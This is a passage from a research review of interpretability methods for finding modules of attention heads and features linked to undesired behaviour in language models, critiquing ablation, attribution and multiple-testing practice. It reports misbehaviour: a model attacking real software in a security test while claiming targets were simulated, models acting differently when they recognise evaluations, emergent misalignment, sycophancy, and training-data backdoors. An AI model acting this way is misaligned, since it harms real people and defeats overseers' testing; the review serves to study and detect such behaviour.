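When OLMoE's heads were first clustered on natural text, the clusters barely matched known types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token (adjusted Rand index 0.006). Xu suspected that heads work together differently depending on which experts the router uses, and that pooling all the texts hid this. Sorting the texts into four groups by their routing and clustering the heads separately for each group raised the best index to 0.191.

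With four groups there are four chances of a good match, so Xu compared this result with a null model of ten random divisions of the same texts into four groups. The best index per division averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. The real result was 3.05 standard deviations above that average, which would count as a success in most clustering studies.

Ablating a module of 22 heads, found in the best group of texts, lowered the loss on those texts by 0.647, so the model's predictions improved. The loss on the other texts fell even more, by 1.245. The comparison with the null model had supported a link between routing and how heads group together, which may well exist, but it did not test whether the heads help the model.

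Xu's explanation is that these heads mostly add noise. Removing them may instead lower the loss by making the model's predictions less confident. The average loss was 4.2 on the module's own texts and 7.6 on the others, so the model gave many of the correct tokens very low probabilities. When a model is confidently wrong, spreading its probability over more tokens lowers the loss without improving its understanding of the text. Accuracy on the module's own texts hardly changed, which fits this explanation. Measuring how spread out the predictions were before and after ablation would help to decide between the two.

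### What a z-score hides

The largest effects in the table are partly a product of how little the random sets varied. The $z$-score is

$$z = \frac{\text{change from the module} - \text{average change from the controls}}{\text{standard deviation of the controls}}$$

For OLMo on natural text, this gives

$$z = \frac{1.435 - (-0.121)}{0.043} = \frac{1.556}{0.043} \approx 36$$

On the artificial text, the standard deviation of the controls was 0.69, 16 times larger, so the same effect would score only $1.556 / 0.69 \approx 2.3$. The five-head module on artificial text raised the loss by more, 1.853, but scored 1.83. A $z$-score of 36 therefore means that the module is easy to tell apart from the random sets, not that it matters 20 times as much as one with a score of 1.8, so a study should also report the raw change.

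The logit needs similar care. Pythia's module on natural text lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu reads this as redundancy, with later layers rebuilding what the module had supplied. But the loss depends on the correct token's logit only in comparison with the others:

$$\text{loss} = -\,l_{\text{correct}} + \log \sum_t e^{\,l_t}$$

where $l_t$ is the logit of token $t$. If the first term rises by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the second term must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens' logits therefore fell by about as much as the correct one's, and a fall shared by every token changes no probabilities. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that this module matters than its logit score of −52.5.

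### How much the five tests prove

Xu's study is one of the few that use ablation to test clusters found from co-activation, and its negative result is particularly useful. The positive results are weaker than they look.

With only five random sets as controls, a module no different from a random set would still do more damage than all five one time in six. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers is also imprecise. That matters little for a score of 36, but it matters for the two modules on artificial text. A $t$-test that allows for the small number of controls gives their effects on the loss a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. A few hundred random sets would fix both problems, and at 2,000 texts per set the extra computing is modest for models of this size.

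The search also relied on an existing classification of the heads. Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched it, and then favoured clusters whose classified heads were mostly of one type. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have no such classification. Xu also tested only one module in each case, out of 36 clusters in the four dense groupings, and chose it because it looked promising. The results show that clustering can find heads that matter, but not how often it does.

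On natural text, the random sets may not have come from the same layers as the modules. Xu matched the layers on artificial text, but for natural text mentions only matching the size. OLMo's natural-text module lies entirely in the first two layers, and ten heads drawn from the rest of the model would include only about one from those layers. If removing early heads generally does more damage, as seems plausible, part of the large effect comes from the heads' position, as it did for Kousar and Zia's blocks.

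Finally, Xu tested each dense module on the same texts that had produced it, and the models could barely do the artificial task. OLMo predicted the right token 1% of the time, with a loss of 9.5, compared with about 10.8 for guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. Removing heads from a model that is already failing reveals little about how it would do the task. The natural-text results for OLMo and Pythia are more convincing, because accuracy started at about 28% and fell much further than in the controls.

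Xu also checked whether using the Ising model mattered. For the dense models, clustering heads by plain mutual information matched the known head types about twice as well as the Ising model did, but Xu did not run ablations on the resulting clusters.

### Attention patterns that mislead

People often treat an attention head's pattern as a label and infer from it what the head does. Xu tested this inference on copies of Pythia and OLMo saved at different points in training. Early in Pythia's training, the heads that attend to the previous token already did so at 74 times the baseline, yet ablating them improved the loss. Early in OLMo's training, heads that would later attend to the first token of the text did not yet show that pattern, but ablating them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating the controls.

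Earlier work on single heads supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers removed each of a transformer's 48 heads in turn. Performance dropped substantially for only 17 of them. Some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, while some with confusing patterns were critical.

### Redundancy

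Ablation can also give a false negative, because other units may take over the work of a real module. The same review cites a 2019 finding that researchers could remove 70% to 90% of the attention heads in BERT, an older language model, with little loss of performance.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known case in GPT-2 Small, where the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. The logit of the right name normally exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57, and ablating all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

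A clustering method could easily find the three heads, and an ablation test could then make them look unimportant. The backups are even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. In that case, activations and attributions from the intact model cannot be used to distinguish the two, so clustering that data cannot put the backup in the right module.

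One way to find backup heads is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and to rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

They also used a much stricter control than random heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real three in depth, damage caused and shift in output. Removing these sets revealed the backups no better than chance (40%), so the backups respond to the loss of the particular heads they replace, not to damage in general.

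This method needs a starting set of heads, which a module could supply. A researcher could ablate the module, look for units whose effect grows, add them and ablate the enlarged group. Ablating a group can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone, far more than shuffled disturbances of the same size did.

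### The strength of an ablation

Xu sets the heads' outputs to zero, which can push a network into unusual states. Xu acknowledges that a gentler intervention might reverse the contrast between the dense models and OLMoE. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that the strength of a zero ablation also varies between prompts.

They used pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, and asked four language models for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. For a neuron with activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they define the dose of an intervention that sets the neuron to $v$ as

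$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is beyond the value for "false". If the two activations are 3 and 2, setting it to zero gives a dose of −5. The same intervention is therefore far stronger on the second pair, relative to the signal. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts is neutral on average, but it also gives different doses to different pairs.

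The ablation dose affects how much other units seem to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of the main neurons and found that the contribution of 68 of them changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 were what they call counterweights, which oppose the verdict in the intact model and oppose it less as the main neurons' signal weakens. In Llama 3 8B, one counterweight went from slightly opposing the verdict to supporting it. On this account, the apparent compensation is a weakening of existing opposition rather than a repair of the damage. A stronger dose weakens that opposition more.

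They established this only for true-or-false verdicts read at a single token, and the relationship is linear only for doses between −1 and 1. Still, the result suggests a better test of a module than a single zero ablation. A researcher can move the module's activations partway, and then fully, to their values on a matched text where the behaviour is absent, and do the same to the random controls. If the behaviour weakens steadily as the module's activations move, the module is a much better candidate than one whose effect appears only when its units are set to zero.

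## How is a module linked to an undesired behaviour?

An ablation test can show that a module affects what the model writes, but not whether that effect is undesired. Shilov and colleagues measure how much removing a module changes the probabilities of the next token, whereas sycophancy or deception usually takes a whole answer to appear. To find which modules in a catalogue may be linked to a behaviour, researchers need a second dataset of answers that a person or another model has graded for that behaviour. They then look for modules whose activity or effect differs between good and bad answers.

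### Correlating module scores with graded answers

The simplest design copies the mouse-liver study, with the model's rate of bad answers in place of body weight. A researcher gives the model a few hundred prompts, samples perhaps 20 answers to each, and records the share that are bad. For each module, the researcher then computes a summary score, such as the eigengene, at the last token of each prompt and correlates it with the share of bad answers across prompts. *ADAG* made this kind of comparison across about 150 versions of the prompt about pills.

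The module's score is computed before the model starts its answer, so the score can't be a by-product of that answer. But prompts differ in many ways, and any of these differences could explain the correlation between the score and the behaviour.

The grade also has to measure the behaviour itself. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) zeroed 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and classified the model's responses to 520 harmful requests. The responses that changed typically went from "I'm unable to assist" to saying that the request was illegal and unethical, which is still a refusal. Only three responses complied, and they kept their disclaimers. A grader that searched for "I'm unable" would have recorded a large drop in refusals.

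### Contrasting good and bad answers

Another design compares good answers with bad ones. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 modules, which they call parcels, by how the features responded to sentences from benchmark datasets. They used no labels for misbehaviour in this step. They then averaged each module's activity over the tokens of each answer, and subtracted the average for bad answers from the average for good ones. They did this for hallucination, social bias, sycophancy and failures to refuse harmful requests. Before clustering, they dropped features active in fewer than 3% of the sentences, which probably removed any feature specific to a rare behaviour.

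Sun and colleagues pool all the good answers and all the bad ones, so the two groups can differ in what the questions are about. Sampling both kinds of answer from the same prompt avoids this. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did so with two OpenAI models in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). One model had learned from inaccurate health information and become misaligned far beyond health, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They kept prompts that led to both good and bad answers, which gave 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They studied single autoencoder features, but the same design can also be used with modules.

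Comparing activations between two answers to the same prompt can't by itself show that a module causes a behaviour. A transformer computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, so the activations are identical up to the first word where the answers differ, and that first difference comes from the random sampling of tokens. If one answer opens with "Absolutely" and the other with "Actually", any difference in a module's activity comes after those words and may only reflect them, though the module could still drive the rest of the answer.

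### Comparing attributions

Attribution avoids this problem because it can differ on the prompt even where the activations are the same. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the answer's loss (its negative log-probability) with respect to $a_t$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compute

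$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

which estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature took its average value. They subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's, then average over tokens and pairs. Both answers share $a_t$, so only the gradients differ:

$$\delta^{\text{bad}}_{i,t} - \delta^{\text{good}}_{i,t} = -\big((g^{\text{bad}}_t - g^{\text{good}}_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

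Suppose a feature is 4 above its average, and its loss gradient is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.05 for the good one. The scores are 0.8 and −0.2, a difference of 1.0. Returning the feature to its average should therefore multiply the odds of the bad answer over the good one by about $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

A module's score is roughly the sum of its members' scores, but the sum can be misleading when members are redundant. If any one of six neurons can produce an effect alone, each has a gradient near zero, so the module appears to have little effect. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as Marks and colleagues do for single features, gives a better estimate if all the members' activations are changed together.

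In both case studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the 100 features with the largest attribution differences against 100 chosen by activation. More of the attribution features could push a model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. However, the activation method compared a misaligned model with a separate aligned one, while the attribution method compared answers within a single model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using attribution.

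### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning caused the behaviour, a researcher can run the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models and look for the modules whose activations changed most. Neurons keep their positions in the network during fine-tuning, so the same list of neurons can define a module in both models. But an autoencoder trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned model less well.

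The largest change in a model's activations after fine-tuning may reflect the subject of the training data rather than the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. It measured how each model's average activations had changed on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. When this difference was added to the model's activations as it wrote, the text resembled the fine-tuning data. For one model trained on risky financial advice, the words associated with the difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

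In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a module of investment vocabulary could change the most even if the recklessness came from elsewhere. A third model, fine-tuned on sound financial advice, would be a useful control. Modules that changed only after the risky training would be more likely sources of the recklessness.

The traces seem to come from overfitting to what all the training texts have in common, and mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed them. A method that finds the responsible module in a narrowly fine-tuned model may therefore do worse on behaviour that a model learned in broader training.

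### Testing thousands of modules

Each design produces one test per module, and a large catalogue contains enough modules for many to pass by luck. With 5,000 modules and the usual threshold of $p = 0.05$, about $5{,}000 \times 0.05 = 250$ would pass even if none had any link to the behaviour. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{5{,}000} = 0.00001$$

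At this threshold, the chance of one or more false hits is at most 5%. Searching for four behaviours raises the number of tests to 20,000 and lowers the threshold to 0.0000025.

The stricter threshold requires more data to detect the same effect. In a paired $t$-test with 35 pairs, the average difference between bad and good answers must be about 0.34 standard deviations to reach $p = 0.05$, but 0.88 to reach $p = 0.00001$. With 148 pairs, 0.38 is enough to reach $p = 0.00001$. A moderate effect could therefore pass the stricter threshold with 148 pairs but fail with 35.

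Sun and colleagues test far fewer modules, but their results still need correcting for multiple tests. The Bonferroni threshold for 270 modules is about 0.00019. They highlight four modules that differ between truthful and hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA, with p-values of 0.038, 0.0068, 0.0052 and $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$. These appear to be uncorrected, in which case only the last would fall below the threshold. They also compare how strongly pairs of modules are correlated, and 270 modules form 36,315 pairs.

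Bonferroni is often too strict when the hits will be tested further. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false hits among the modules that pass. With $m$ modules and a target share $q$, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and keeps those $k$ modules. If $k$ is 40 with $m = 5{,}000$ and $q = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.0008. About four modules would fall below that cutoff by chance, a tenth of the 40 that pass.

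*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes another way to control this share, called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy.

According to the same work, intervention doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 28% of the time, and a researcher ablates each of 5,000 modules in turn and grades 50 answers per module. Even if no module had any effect, about 80 of the ablations would produce seven or fewer harmful answers by chance, instead of the expected 14. Researchers need to retest the best candidates on fresh answers, and should expect the effects to shrink.

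### Shuffling labels within prompts

A permutation test works here as it does for module preservation, except that the researcher shuffles the "good" and "bad" labels of the answers. The shuffling has to respect the prompts. Take a module that responds only to medical topics:

| Prompt | Module's score on each answer | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Poetry | 2 | 1 of 5 |

The average score is $(4 \times 8 + 2)/5 = 6.8$ for bad answers and $(8 + 4 \times 2)/5 = 3.2$ for good ones. With ten prompts of each kind, shuffling the labels across all 100 answers would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times, so the module would seem strongly linked to the bad answers. But the module's score is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so shuffling the labels only within each prompt always gives a gap of 3.6, and the p-value is 1.

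Prompts whose answers are all good or all bad contribute nothing to this test, so it helps to select prompts that produce both. With one good and one bad answer per prompt, each shuffle swaps the labels in each pair with probability 1/2. Ten pairs allow only 1,024 arrangements, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.002. Reaching 0.00001 takes at least 18 pairs and about 100,000 random shuffles.

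A shortcut also works for modules that overlap or have correlated activations. In each shuffle, the researcher records only the largest standardised difference among all 5,000 modules. A real difference is significant after correction if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. A thousand shuffles are enough.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they link brain cells to behaviour. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for recordings from mice, checks its error rate on data that should contain no link. One check shifts the record of behaviour in time, another pairs one mouse's brain activity with a different mouse's behaviour, and a third uses simulated cells. Each check compares the number of links found with the expected number. The same approach would work for modules if researchers ran the whole search on shuffled labels and counted the modules it flagged.

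### Topic, tone and length

Shuffling within prompts protects only against differences between prompts. Without it, topic is the most obvious confound. Sun and colleagues found that a module for identifying countries was more active in hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA but in truthful answers on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. They conclude that the two datasets involve different kinds of hallucination. Another possible explanation is that questions about countries were harder than average for the model in TruthfulQA and easier in NQ-Open.

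Pairing answers to the same prompt doesn't remove differences in tone. Sycophantic answers tend to be warm, so a module for warm writing would separate them from blunt ones even if it didn't cause the sycophancy. But tone is sometimes part of the cause. The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case studies. It responds to provocative, emotionally charged writing, and strengthening it made both behaviours more common.

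To separate tone from agreement, a researcher can write warm and cold versions of both the agreeing and the disagreeing answer, and look for modules that are linked to agreement in both tones. However, the model didn't produce these answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers sampled from the model, because attribution then estimates what caused those answers.

Answer length can distort the scores even after averaging over tokens. Part of Sun and colleagues' hallucination detector measures how far the correlations between certain modules fall below their usual values in good answers. Correlations computed from fewer tokens are noisier, and noise alone can produce shortfalls. With 25 pairs of modules and independent tokens, the expected total shortfall is about 3.8 for a ten-token answer and 1.0 for a 100-token answer, even if the true correlations are the same. A detector could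 therefore learn to recognise short answers. Comparing answers of similar length, or only the first few dozen tokens of each, reduces this problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers usually collect examples of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise, comparing activations from good and bad answers will pick out a module for detecting tests. Removing that module might make the model behave worse.

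A module for "this is a simulation" could also correlate with bad conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In reruns, the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

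Models now very often recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When a model suspects a test almost every time, its suspicion can't explain much of the difference between its good and bad answers in the test. But a module found from those answers may matter only when the model suspects a test. Comparing test answers with ordinary conversations also has a problem, because it would mostly find modules for recognising tests.

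Discarding transcripts that mention a test isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for recognition in Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and scored 43% of the model's audit transcripts as ones where recognition shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company reported little about the size or direction of this effect. For module searches, the best available approach is probably to score each answer for both recognition and the behaviour, then compare good and bad answers with similar recognition scores.

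### Recognising a behaviour without producing it

Even a contrast free of these confounds can point to a module that has no part in producing the behaviour. For example, a language model needs to represent flattery to follow a novel in which a courtier flatters a king, and the module it uses for this may also be active when the model reads flattery it has just written. Other modules detect a behaviour and help prevent it. A module that recognises harmful requests and triggers refusals will be active on prompts where misbehaviour is possible.

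Probes have the same limitation, since they show where information is readable but not whether the model uses it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes to tell sycophantic outputs from others and found that only a few of Gemma 3's attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried this information. It then steered those heads to test whether the model used it.

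Searching for modules by association can flag a module that doesn't cause the behaviour and miss one that does. Both errors occurred in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026). Two attention heads looked specific to particular kinds of sycophancy, but zeroing either one barely changed the output distribution (KL divergence below 0.00025). The most sycophancy-specific head was found only through ablation.

### The causal evidence

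Strong evidence that a module contributes to an undesired behaviour requires showing that removing the module reduces the behaviour, strengthening the module increases it, the model keeps its other abilities, and the effect holds on new prompts.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing suppressed each candidate feature in the misaligned model and amplified it in an aligned one. They then had GPT-5 grade the new answers and compared the changes with the usual range for random features. Amplifying features in an aligned model is sensible because a model that already misbehaves often has less room to get worse.

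For other abilities, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) is a good template. It tests the model on questions asked both plainly and with a user asserting a wrong answer, and reports three numbers for each set of ablated heads: accuracy on the plain questions, accuracy under pressure, and the share of questions where the model gives the user's wrong answer. The third number alone would be misleading, because a model that produced gibberish would never give the user's wrong answer. The paper ranks heads by how well removing them suppresses sycophancy while preserving accuracy, because a head that carries the user's opinion may also have other functions.

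The most important abilities to test are those closest to the undesired behaviour. A model that stops agreeing with users who are wrong should still agree with those who are right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) removed the directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement or sycophantic praise from the residual stream, one behaviour at a time. A linear score could then detect the removed behaviour no better than chance, but could still detect the other two. This suggests that an intervention could reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing genuine agreement, but the test measured what was detectable in the activations, not what the model wrote. A test of refusal also has to include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on refusing harmful ones.

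The effect of a module should be measured on prompts that weren't used to find it, because the effect may be tuned to the search prompts. Sun and colleagues chose the steering strength on one set of prompts, then measured the effect of that strength on another. The test set also has to be large enough. In *Perturbation Probing*, removing 20 neurons from Qwen3.5-2B eliminated sycophancy on all 30 questions tested, but with so few questions the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Ideally, some of the new prompts would cover topics and situations that the search didn't.

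The pattern of results also helps to identify what the module does:

| Behaviour after removal | Behaviour after strengthening | Other abilities after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Survive | The module helps to produce the behaviour |
| Falls | Falls or stays the same | Decline | Removal damages the model in general |
| Rises | Falls | Survive | The module restrains the behaviour |
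| Stays the same | Stays the same | Survive | The module only recognises the behaviour |
| Stays the same | Rises | Survive | Backups replace the module, or it can cause the behaviour but normally doesn't |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Searching for backup heads, as Gong and colleagues did, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

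## What has been found in models that misbehave?

Most research on misbehaving models starts from a known behaviour and uses labelled examples to pick out single features, heads or weights. The pill example in *ADAG* and the sandbagging study of Niyigaba and colleagues are among the few cases where researchers grouped the units first. Researchers have used clustering for longer on image classifiers, but to group inputs instead of units.

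### Clustering inputs to expose hidden faults

An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor, for example by adding photographs of stop signs that carry a small sticker and the label "speed limit". The trained network then works normally, except that it classifies stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, searched for such images by taking all the training images with the same label, recording their activations in the last hidden layer, and splitting these into two clusters with k-means. Real speed limit signs and stickered stop signs get the same label for different reasons, so their activations tend to differ. K-means would split clean data too, so a suspicious cluster needs a further test. One option is to retrain the network without the cluster.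 If the retrained network classifies most of the cluster's images as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed a heatmap for each image showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's decision, then clustered the heatmaps. In one cluster of horse pictures, the classifier relied on a source tag printed on the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse images. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made it classify the car as a horse.

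Both methods group the rows of the table, so they show which examples the network handles unusually but not which units are responsible. Attackers have since designed triggers that keep poisoned and clean examples mixed together in the activations, which defeats the first method. Follow-up work on the second method used such clusters to correct the classifiers.

*Gotta Catch them all* applies input clustering to sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers wrote 948 situations in which a user puts social pressure on the model. They ran each one with a neutral system prompt and with three persona prompts that made the model agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They subtracted the neutral activations to remove what the situation contributed. K-means at layer 18 then recovered the conditions perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.0. A language model that read only the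 answers picked the right condition out of five 57.8% of the time.

K-means may have reached the perfect score only by recovering which prompt the model had read. The same persona prompt came before all 948 situations, so the subtraction leaves mainly the effect of that prompt. In situations without persona prompts, a probe at layer 18 separated the three kinds of sycophancy with 96.7% accuracy, but it was trained on labelled examples and did not use clustering. The researchers acknowledge that this separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations.

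### Removing gender from a biased classifier

Marks and colleagues built text classifiers with the same kind of fault as the horse classifier. They trained a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M and another on Gemma 2 2B to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do well in training by detecting gender alone. They tested the classifiers on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

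To repair the classifier, they used attribution to find the autoencoder features that contributed to its accuracy, which gave 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. A person then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession, such as one that promotes female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set these features to zero, then retrained the linear layer on the same one-sided biographies.

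| Change to the classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features set to zero | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant features set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons most responsible for gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
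| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. After retraining, the repaired classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose which ones to remove. This was because the neurons that encoded gender also helped to identify the profession.

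This is the cleanest removal of an undesired behaviour among these cases, and it has a random control, but it involved no clustering. The autoencoders learned the features without labels, the researchers used profession labels to narrow them down, and a person made the final choice. The researchers already knew what the bias was because they had built it into the data.

Clustering by co-activation could easily have failed here. In the training biographies, "nurse" and "woman" always occur together, so features for the two would tend to fire on the same texts and land in the same module. Removing that module would destroy the classifier's knowledge of nursing along with its bias. To separate the features, a researcher would have to cluster on other text, where "nurse" and "woman" don't always occur together.

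### Emergent misalignment

Language models trained to misbehave in one narrow way sometimes become malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on either insecure code or bad advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

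To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations at its middle layer, then narrowed the features down in stages:

1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
2. They amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o, and had another model grade the answers for misalignment.
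3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

Suppressing these features in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the others respond to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the models gave misaligned answers only once that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

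The features came from unlabelled text, but the researchers chose the ten by comparing a model known to misbehave with its original and by grading answers for the known behaviour. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. They do not know whether the steering stage would work without a known behaviour to grade, and they describe their case as relatively easy because the misbehaviour was prominent and the fine-tuning was brief.

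*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The researchers averaged the change in activations at the last token before the answer, found the 200 autoencoder features whose directions best matched it, and picked ten of these per model by hand, with the help of automatic labels and steering scores. The Llama features include ones for evil personas, psychological manipulation and scams, and the Qwen features include ones for sarcasm and fictional villains.

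They then set the ten features to zero at a single layer and sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions. Misaligned answers became much less common but did not disappear, and the answers stayed coherent. The evidence is weaker than OpenAI's because they did not ablate a random group of features for comparison. In Llama, the activations of the ten features also rose in a model trained on good data, though less, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. About 0.5% of the text used to train the autoencoders was misaligned, which may have made such features easier to find.

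Neither study clustered the features. OpenAI's top features have directions more similar to one another than random features do, so clustering by direction might have grouped several of them. Whether they also activate together is untested.

### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

A model that agrees with a false claim may or may not have detected the error. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, investigated this in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. To study sycophancy, Pandey compared prompts in which a user gives a wrong answer to a trivia question with prompts in which the user gives the right one. To study what the paper calls lying, Pandey compared false and true statements that the model had to evaluate. Each attention head's score on a task was the size of the difference in its output between the two kinds of prompt.

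Pandey kept the top $\sqrt{N}$ of each model's $N$ heads for each task, so two unrelated rankings would share about one head. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, the two lists of 15 shared 13 heads. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the second task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15.

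Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but barely changed accuracy on the true-or-false statements (69% to 70%). The heads therefore reduce sycophancy, probably by carrying a signal that the user is wrong. A developer who removed this group because of its association with sycophancy would make the model far more sycophantic.

The claim that sycophancy and lying share a circuit is harder to accept. Both comparisons contrast a false claim in the prompt with a true one, so heads that detect false claims should rank highly on both, whatever the model goes on to say. A third task is closer to lying, because the prompt told the model to assert a falsehood. On that task, the median overlap with the sycophancy heads across seven models was 36% (range 25% to 74%), which is well above chance but much lower than the headline figure. The evidence that factual accuracy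 survives also varies in strength. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% both before and after the heads were zeroed, which is what guessing would give.

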